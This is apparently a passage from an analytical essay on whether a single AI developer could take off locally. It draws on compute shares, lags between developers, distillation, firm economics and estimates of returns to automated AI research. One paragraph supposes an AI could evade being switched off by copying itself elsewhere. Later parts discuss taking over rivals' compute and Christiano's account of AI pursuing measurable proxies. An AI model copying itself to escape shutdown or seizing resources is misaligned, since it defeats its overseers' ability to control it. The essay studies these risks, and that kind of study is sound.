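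*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two lags, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level and the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Published figures nearly always give the first, because the second requires a forecast. The two can be far apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, so the 3.4-month lag is a poor guide to when GLM's developers would reach that level.

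Some followers close part of the gap by asking a leader's stronger model a large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. This passes on much of what the stronger model has learned, and because the answers are ordinary text, the two models don't need to represent knowledge the same way internally. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers this way, and Google has a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what made it work so well.

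Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the method reduces the compute a follower needs by several times. About four billion tokens, or pieces of words, can be enough to transfer abilities from DeepSeek-R1 to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the copies are uneven, and easier tests can make them look closer to the original than they are. A copy of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters got 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but 29 percent on a harder mathematics contest, compared with R1's 80 percent.

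This kind of copying counts as a spillover, since Hanson's argument doesn't require followers to be original. But the copying depends on the leader letting others use its best model. It also does little to help a follower overtake the leader, because the follower is learning to do what the leader's model can already do.

Developers also publish less than they used to. Google's researchers described the transformer in full in 2017, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the network's size and the sources of its training text. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, and the company hid o1's raw reasoning from users. Rivals still matched o1 sooner than they had matched GPT-3 or GPT-4, so secrecy about methods hasn't obviously slowed them down. But by 2024 there were more rivals with more money, and researchers already knew the basic idea behind o1.

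### Models that stay inside the company

All of these lags start when a company releases a model, which can be long after it finishes training. OpenAI had GPT-4 ready 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. During those seven months, outsiders could compare their models only with GPT-4's predecessors.

A short public lag therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the private one. Suppose each company waits for some time between finishing a model and releasing it. Then

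private lag = public lag + leader's wait − rival's wait

If both companies wait equally long before releasing their models, the public lag equals the private lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the Anthropic model it matched. If Anthropic had held its model back for 114 days, the wait that Cloutier and colleagues suppose for an earlier Anthropic model, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro at once, the private lag would have been 178 days.

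If the leader never releases its best model, there is no limit to how far ahead it could be. Its best public model would stop improving, so rivals would appear to catch up in public comparisons. They could actually be falling further behind, because they would have no outputs from the unreleased model to train on and no product to examine.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because they had struggled to make the new ones safe enough to release. Unreleased models helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results. Mills doesn't measure how far ahead the unreleased models are, so her report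 can't be used to estimate the lead in months.

Her report is much better evidence that a few companies are ahead of everyone else than that one project is ahead of all the others. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, and Google may too. A local takeoff would require one of these companies to pull well ahead of the others, and very little is publicly known about how their best internal models compare.

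News of the models has also leaked. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, so any competitor that follows the news knows that something much better is possible and has reason to look for it. But competitors can't examine a model that stays inside the company. They may hear about it within weeks and still have to discover the method themselves, unless someone who knows it talks or changes jobs.

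## What the concentration of computing power changes

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a small team with a cheap machine could become more powerful than the rest of the world. By the end of 2025, three AI developers each used computing power equivalent to more than a million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022. A developer of that size depends on chip makers, power companies, investors and customers, as Hanson would expect. But it is already far larger than the team they argued about, so it would need to grow much less to reach that point.

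### The cost of staying at the frontier

A decade ago the most expensive AI training run cost less than a million dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the record by July 2026 in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, so the record has roughly doubled every year since that model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year, which would have multiplied costs about 65 times over the same period. Poleg's series probably misses some of the most expensive runs, because it covers only some models and developers now publish little about their newest ones. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) predicted runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027, and either growth rate makes that plausible.

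The final training run is only part of the expense, because developers also need computers for experiments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Few companies supply AI chips or the machines used to make them. Epoch AI's records of who owns AI chips cover only five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of these machines in operation is growing by only about 20 percent a year.

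### Who owns the computers and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But these companies rent much of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably gets less than half of Google's computing power.

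Who uses the chips matters more for a takeoff. The middle column of the table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares assume that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The last column shows how many times each developer's computing power would have to double to match everyone else's combined, if everyone else's stayed the same.

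| Developer | Computing power used, in H100s | Share of world total | Doublings to match the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 3.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 3.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 3.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 4.6 |

These numbers are rough. DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, and the world total could be as low as 12 million if new chips take six months to install. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world total.

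A project that starts at a twentieth of the size of the rest of the world must double about 4.3 times relative to everyone else to catch up, whereas one that starts at a millionth must double 20 times. The larger project would have to double every six and a half days to catch up in four weeks, or every five and a half months to catch up in two years. Its larger starting size removes most of the growth that made Hanson's original target look absurd.

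### What a share of computing power measures

Epoch AI compares chips by the number of simple arithmetic operations each can perform per second at its peak. By this measure, a recent Google chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure leaves out how well a developer uses its chips and what it uses them for, so two developers with equal shares of computing power can have very different models.

A share of computing power is also very different from a share of world output. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about 0.06 percent of world output. This overstates Anthropic's share, since much of the money pays for things other companies produced. By output, Anthropic would need almost 11 doublings to match the rest of the world, compared with 3.6 by computing power.

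OpenAI's share of the computing used for AI research is probably much larger than either figure, though harder to measure. Companies use many AI chips only to recommend videos, choose advertisements or answer customers' questions. If the five developers in the table devoted equal fractions of their chips to research, OpenAI would have about 28 percent of their combined research computing and would need only 1.3 doublings to match the other four together. This calculation overstates OpenAI's position somewhat because it omits Chinese developers, universities, Microsoft and Amazon.

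Hanson's condition for a takeover concerns the whole economy, so world output is the natural measure today. A company with half the world's AI chips would still need other people's mines, farms and ports. But as AI systems do more of the world's work, a share of the chips becomes more like a share of output. In an economy where AI did nearly all the work, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would start about three doublings from parity. The local scenario is therefore least plausible at the start of the transition and becomes more plausible as the economy comes to depend on AI.

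### How fast a share can grow

OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, while the world's has roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest users start with a combined 20 percent of the world's total and grow at OpenAI's rate. If the world's total kept roughly tripling each year, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five.

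The illustration assumes that the world's total computing power keeps tripling, so everyone else's has to grow more slowly each year, by only 28 percent in the fifth. If everyone else's kept tripling instead, the two leaders would have just over half of the total after five years. Either way, the process takes years and involves two companies, so it is far from a local takeoff.

Building more data centres cannot speed up an AI takeoff very much. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, enough for several hundred thousand homes, takes about two years to build. World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at the present rate unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. A takeoff lasting weeks would have to come mostly from using existing chips better or getting hold of other people's.

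The second can happen through ordinary trade. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from SpaceXAI, a competitor, for a sum that could reach $15 billion a year. The first data centre alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and about half of what SpaceXAI was using. A single contract moved a noticeable share of the world's AI computing from one frontier developer to another.

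Trade also passes some of the leader's gains to its suppliers, as Hanson would predict. The rental price of an H100 normally falls as the chip ages, but Wiblin reports that it rose by half in the months after AI agents took off in December 2025. A developer that suddenly wanted most of the world's chips would push the price up much further, and the companies that rent chips to its rivals would make large profits from its success.

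### What ties a developer to everyone else

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which contains the most detailed account so far of how a frontier developer obtains its computers. In the first half of the year the company spent $482 million on property and equipment of its own. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June it had also signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet begun. Some of its contracts for power and data centres run for 20 years, although the chips inside will be out of date long before then.

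Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz thinks it has committed to computing. It needs customers to pay for the rest, but many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A project that hid its best work for several years and sold nothing could not pay bills this large.

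Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic has warned that these suppliers could put their own needs first when chips are scarce, or learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These risks are examples of interdependence and leaks, which Hanson listed in 2008 among the forces that keep competitors close together.

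Some of these ties would constrain an AI more than others during a takeoff. An AI that could earn money in thousands of new ways would not need its current customers, and lenders would have little influence over it once it no longer needed credit. But its chips would still be in buildings that other companies run, using power that other companies supply. Those companies could switch the machines off if they noticed the danger in time and the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere.

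### One winner or a few

AI models are expensive to develop and comparatively cheap to run. If F is the cost of developing a model, q is the amount of work customers buy from it, and c is the cost of supplying each unit, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and $1 per unit to run. A developer that sells 4 billion units has an average cost of $2, while one that sells 1 billion units of an equally good model has an average cost of $5. The larger seller can charge $3, make a large profit and bankrupt the smaller one.

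In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. It is also cheaper for one company to make several related models than for separate companies to make one each. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where developers spend less on each model. They also argued that because the same models can help with almost any work, companies competing to supply them may, in the extreme case, be competing for the whole economy.

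Anthropic's accounts show the low running costs described above. The company spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, while its revenue was $16.3 billion. But low running costs do not imply that only one developer can survive. The number of survivors depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of staying in it. Suppose each developer must spend $20 billion a year on research and training, and keeps 70 cents of every dollar of sales after running costs. A market with $100 billion in annual sales can then support three developers, and one with $300 billion can support ten.

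Growth in demand won't necessarily bring in new competitors. Sales have recently grown much faster than costs. Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 160 percent of its revenue in 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026. That should leave room for more developers, but existing ones can spend their larger income on larger models. If the cost of keeping up also triples to $60 billion, the $300 billion market supports only three developers again.

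No developer can currently serve everybody. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it could obtain. While chips are this scarce, a company with a slightly better or cheaper model has to leave much of the market to others.

When Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader. By October 2024 the field had at least 14 companies, according to Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) described fierce competition among the leading developers, but still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later. In late 2026 the closest contest is among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45 percent in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks it struggled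 against OpenAI and others. Such quick changes in position suggest that the market has a few large developers for now, and that the leader has little protection against being overtaken.

Even a monopoly would not by itself be a local takeoff, because a monopolist that sells its model to everyone also makes its customers more productive, and they keep part of the gain. Fixed costs make a larger seller's product cheaper but not more capable, so they don't fit Hanson's exception for systems whose capability grows disproportionately with size. The scaling laws give little support to that exception, since each further reduction in a model's error takes more computing than the last. The first developer to reach a threshold in usefulness could still benefit, however.

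### Marx and the size of firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson uses the economics of firm size to compare his opponents with Marx. Marx expected a monopolist to dominate each industry, and these monopolists then to merge. Many people still find this plausible, but Hanson writes that most scholars don't think even unregulated firms would become so huge.

Growing has costs as well as benefits. Since Ronald Coase raised the question in 1937, economists have asked why companies make some things themselves and buy others. Making a thing is usually better when it has to fit closely with the company's central decisions, or when a contract could not specify it well. For example, a restaurant plans its own menu but buys its electricity. Buying lets a company choose among competing suppliers who specialise in the work and lose money if they do it badly. A manager inside a large company often has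 less knowledge and weaker incentives than those suppliers, so Hanson expects firms to stay small unless there is a particular reason to be big.

Hanson's comparison with Marx is a good argument against the idea that efficiency alone will merge the economy into one company, but it is less useful against the prediction that one company will dominate AI. Marx was wrong about the economy as a whole, but many individual industries have become very concentrated, including the manufacture of the machines that make AI chips. Hanson would have to add that dominating AI is different from dominating the whole economy, which is true only while AI does a modest part of the world's work.

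The AI industry mostly fits the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computers and concentrate on models. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of the computing it used, before SpaceX bought it and it became SpaceXAI. It ended 2025 with the least computing power of the five companies, and SpaceX has since begun renting computing to its competitors. Google is the main counterexample, since it designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models, but about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers.

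Anthropic is now taking a modest step from buying computing power towards providing its own. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in buildings that other companies run for it alone. In line with the theory, it is doing this because it can't easily write a contract that stops a supplier who is also a competitor from favouring itself in a shortage. But its partners still find the land, secure the power and manage the sites.

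### When labour can be copied

Several limits on a firm's size exist because its workers are human. Good managers are scarce, and training takes years. Employees have aims of their own, and information gets lost as it passes up through layers of supervisors. A company that can copy an AI worker avoids some of these limits. Once it has one excellent AI manager, it can run ten thousand copies, all with the same training and, if the developers have done their job well, the same loyalties. It could enter a new industry without recruiting anyone from it.

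Copying an AI does not remove every limit. Ten thousand identical AI managers will make the same mistakes, and somebody still has to find out what customers in Nairobi want. Each copy also needs chips that could be used for something else. A developer that can earn $10 an hour by selling a chip's work to a drug company should not use the chip to earn $8 an hour running its own drug company. Established firms have laboratories, licences and experience, so selling to them will often pay better than replacing them.

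AI systems that can read a thousand offers, negotiate terms and check the work would also make it cheaper for firms to buy from one another, just as copied managers make it cheaper for them to grow. If everyone can hire the same AI workers, it is hard to say whether firms would get larger or smaller, and the history Hanson relies on remains a reasonable guide.

If an AI developer kept its best AI workers for itself, its own costs of growing would fall while other firms' costs of competing stayed the same. It might then earn more by opening a drug company than by selling to one. This was not possible in Marx's time, because a factory owner could not copy his best engineer, and a rival could hire the engineer away.

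AI research is the work developers are least likely to outsource, because it is tied to their central decisions and they could not describe it to a contractor without revealing their methods. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have its models do this research on themselves, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Developers rent chips, buildings and power, but they keep in-house the one activity that could make a leader grow faster than everyone else.

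## Whether automated AI research lets a leader pull away

A frontier developer can use its newest model to help design the next one before anyone outside the company has seen it. If the model helps enough, the developer with the best model also improves fastest, and its lead widens. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. Hanson asked what would let one project innovate so much better than everyone else, and automated AI research is probably the best answer his opponents have.

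### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated his 2008 argument about self-improving AI as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms, how much extra thinking can it then do?

He sketched three answers, again using k from nuclear physics. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. For example, performance might grow only with the logarithm of effort, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually takes over the world's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.

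If k is well above one, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky's evidence for this was that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently didn't need exponentially more natural selection. He admitted that this comparison was greatly oversimplified.

How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on how long each round takes. In the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that are released late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI can rewrite its software or get hold of existing computers quickly, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

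The difference affects who gains, because many companies help build and supply a chip factory and share in the proceeds, while a project can rewrite its own software without anyone else's help. But a high k doesn't imply that one project will win, since if k is well above one for every developer, all of them take off. Yudkowsky himself asked about k both for a single AI and for a worldwide population of AIs.

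### The growth economist's version

Economists describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = c · A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a constant staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, ideas get harder to find, and the yearly percentage gain falls unless the staff grows.

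Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+λ)

and the percentage growth rate rises over time if φ + λ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as

λ/(1−φ) > 1

The left side is the returns to research, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort when both grow steadily. If it exceeds one, each doubling of effort produces more than enough AI researchers to supply the next doubling, and growth accelerates without any new computers or staff. Taken literally, the equation then implies infinite quality at a finite date, so it must stop being true at some point.

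Crossing the threshold may speed up growth only gradually. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the returns to research are 1.2. Each doubling then takes 93 percent as long as the one before, so the software has to improve about a thousandfold before its doubling time halves. This acceleration also requires AI to do all the work, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

### How large the returns are

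Nobody can observe φ and λ directly. But if software improves at a steady percentage rate, the returns to research equal its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while leading developers' staff has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates, including one from Forethought:

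| What researchers measured | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below one. The estimates may also be too high, because developers gained many more computers over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to extra staff may have come from extra experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count compute for experiments as part of research effort, and their rough figure is exactly one.

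### Experiments and remaining human work

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If research needs experiments and thinking in fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips will mostly wait for results.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In a simple model, this implies that the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.6. (Above one, more of one input can make up indefinitely for a lack of the other.)

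But the largest models also grew. If researchers need experiments close to the size of those models, each experiment now takes more compute, and the elasticity estimated from the same data is about zero. Compute then limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could accelerate only if φ exceeded 1, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves, and Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

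The two results contradict each other, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, and this assumption meant that the number of large experiments each company could run hardly varied.

A shortage of compute would slow both the leader and its rivals. Each developer's progress would depend heavily on how many chips it had, and the largest developers have similar numbers. That would support Hanson's view, unless one developer became much better than the rest at choosing which experiments to run.

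Human work that AI can't yet do is another limit. The Stanford economist Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links because the slowest necessary task holds back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises the version he published that summer in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. A desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent.

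AI research probably has fewer weak links than the whole economy, since it needs no crops or building permits for its daily work. A simple version of the model that Tadepalli uses shows how much the remaining weak links matter. Suppose AI does some research tasks instantly and at no cost, people concentrate on the others, and every task is needed in fixed proportion. Research can then go at most twice as fast if AI does half the tasks, 10 times as fast if it does 90 percent, and 100 times as fast if it does 99 percent. These limits are much higher if more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another.

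The last few percent therefore matter a great deal, and automating them could let a leader pull away. How far ahead it gets depends on how quickly developers automate that remainder. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete removes about 60 percent of the remaining human work. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, a rival three months behind a leader that had automated 99 percent of its research would have automated about 98 percent. The leader's limit would be about 1.9 times as high as the rival's with fixed proportions, and about 5 times as high with the degree of flexibility Tadepalli prefers. Those are substantial advantages, but neither developer would reach its limit without far more AI labour than it could use.

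Progress may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts that need the same amount of compute. If AI cuts one part's compute to zero but can't improve the other, the algorithm becomes only twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where it can check results quickly, for example by testing whether code runs faster. A developer could therefore speed up its software optimisation but improve much less at biology or business. It would pull ahead on the measures AI researchers care about without becoming correspondingly powerful.

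### How well AI does AI research in 2026

Companies report large gains. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people often overrate tools they enjoy using.

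Cunningham and colleagues asked whether even the fourfold figure would be enough to make growth self-sustaining. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculated that a one-point gain would have to raise research effort by 15 percent. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the feedback was too weak, even with a productivity figure that they think is very likely too high.

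This average may hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only a fifth in total, the last eight would have had to raise it by about 16 percent each to reach a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback is probably getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The most direct test of AI as a researcher came in October. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which researchers call taste. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment on a single H100 chip and reported back. Each run had 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and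 Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human to reach a comparable score. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate its efficiency at 2.3 times the human level, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

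For several reasons, this is not a good measure of whole research careers. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to their speed in reaching them, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. No one tested whether the models could pick a problem worth solving.

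The models also proposed nothing that counted as a new invention in 540 final submissions, which mostly tuned or combined known methods. The human experts produced no new inventions either. They combined known methods in 72 percent of their submissions and substantially altered a known method in 8 percent. The test therefore gives no evidence that humans are more inventive over 40 hours of computing, and it provides little evidence about whether humans or models would be first to invent something as important as the transformer.

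AI does worse at judging proposals before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which was better 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The experts may sometimes be wrong, and an AI that can run experiments cheaply has less need to judge proposals in advance.

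### Whether an explosion is near

These measurements have not produced agreement. Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs spread over the published estimates, and growth became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the spread of inputs. Growth fails to sustain itself unless AI both takes over more kinds of research task and gets cheaper to run. His more useful finding is that the falling cost was the weaker of these two trends in 80 percent of the runs. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so it does not test the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu.

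Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into two existing models. In one, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the other, by Cunningham and colleagues, growth became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, this happened only in the upper half of the range, and not at all when experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. That seems right, because the results depend on a few months of rapid improvement on small problems continuing and carrying over to large ones.

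Forecasts differ as widely. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI would be able to build its successor without help. Even an AI that can do this might not cause an explosion, because each successor could be harder to improve than the last.

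Jones's expectation of modest economic growth is also compatible with very fast AI research, because he is forecasting the output of the whole economy, which has many weak links outside computing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that automation has historically produced gains mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, so the gains build up as the machines improve. A developer could therefore be far ahead in AI for years before its lead appeared in output statistics.

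On this evidence, AI research had probably not become self-sustaining by the autumn of 2026. It could do so within a few years, but the estimates are too weak to justify great confidence either way.

### How a short lag becomes a wide lead

Self-sustaining growth wouldn't necessarily produce a local takeoff rather than an economy-wide one, because developers who shared every improvement immediately would accelerate together.

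At the opposite extreme, imagine two developers with the same methods and the same number of chips that share nothing at all. One starts three months behind. It goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, so it stays three months behind forever. Spillover would shorten the lag, and extra chips for the leader would lengthen it. But even if neither happens, the gap in capability can change enormously, because

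gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Gap with a three-month lag | Gap with a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.19 times | 1.06 times |
| Six months | 1.41 times | 1.12 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| Month | 8 times | 2 times |
| Week | about 8,000 times | about 20 times |

Even if Hanson is right that automated research speeds up the leader and its rivals equally, the leader can still end up far ahead, which weakens his case.

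An eightfold lead in software efficiency could let a developer as large as today's leaders do as much AI work as the rest of the world combined. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about a ninth of the world's AI computing power, so everyone else together used about eight times as much. With such a lead, OpenAI would still be much smaller than the rest of the economy.

Present trends imply much smaller gaps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, estimates that the total research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, compared with 4 percent for human researchers. This combines a 2.5-fold increase from more computers with a 10-fold increase from more efficient software. At that pace, a three-month lead gives 2.2 times as much research effort. By the efficiency trend that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the same lead is equivalent to doubling the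 compute available for experiments. Measured by the quality of the final results, the advantage is only 15 percent.

Gentle acceleration wouldn't change this quickly. Suppose returns to research are 1.2, as in the earlier example, and a leader is twice as good as a rival three months behind it. Ten more doublings would take the leader about 21 months and leave it 3.8 times as good as the rival. For the gap to reach eightfold or more in a short time, research would have to speed up much more sharply, perhaps because AI takes over the last human tasks.

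The lag may also shrink. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, as it would have to under Hanson's historical trend, the leader's proportional lead doesn't grow. The leader is 1.19 times as far along as the follower with a three-month lag and yearly doubling, and also with a lag of about a week and monthly doubling.

Automation will speed up some parts of catching up more than others. AI can reconstruct a method or find a bug very quickly, and better algorithms shorten training runs, but buying chips and connecting them to power will still take months. The leader would also lose fewer sales to secrecy if it needed to hide its advance for only a few weeks.

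The leader can also gain in ways that rivals can't copy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which a company's better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better models. A rival that learns the leader's methods still doesn't have the leader's chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large differences in capability and power.

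Such a wide lead might not last. If improvements become harder to find and capability goes back to doubling once a year, a rival that stays three months behind will again be nearly as capable as the leader. To make its eightfold advantage permanent, the leader would have to use the period of fast growth to take over its rivals' computers or otherwise stop them from catching up.

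## Whether an economy-wide AI transition could still be catastrophic

In 2017 Hanson argued that if no AI developer gets far enough ahead to take over, and the gains spread across many firms and countries as he expects, society has little reason to worry about AI yet. He reasoned that whoever built an AI system would have good reason to keep it under control, as the owners of a company do now. He thought outsiders needed to be concerned only if they expected a local takeoff or wanted the present generation to control all later ones.

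Others have described catastrophes that could happen even if nobody wins the race.

### Goals that people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that developers train AI largely by trial and error, which works best when they can measure the result. An AI can learn to win someone's vote by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way to help that person decide which candidate would bring about the society they want, because nobody can score the answer soon enough. Christiano therefore expects AI to be much better at reducing reported crime, for example, than at preventing crime.

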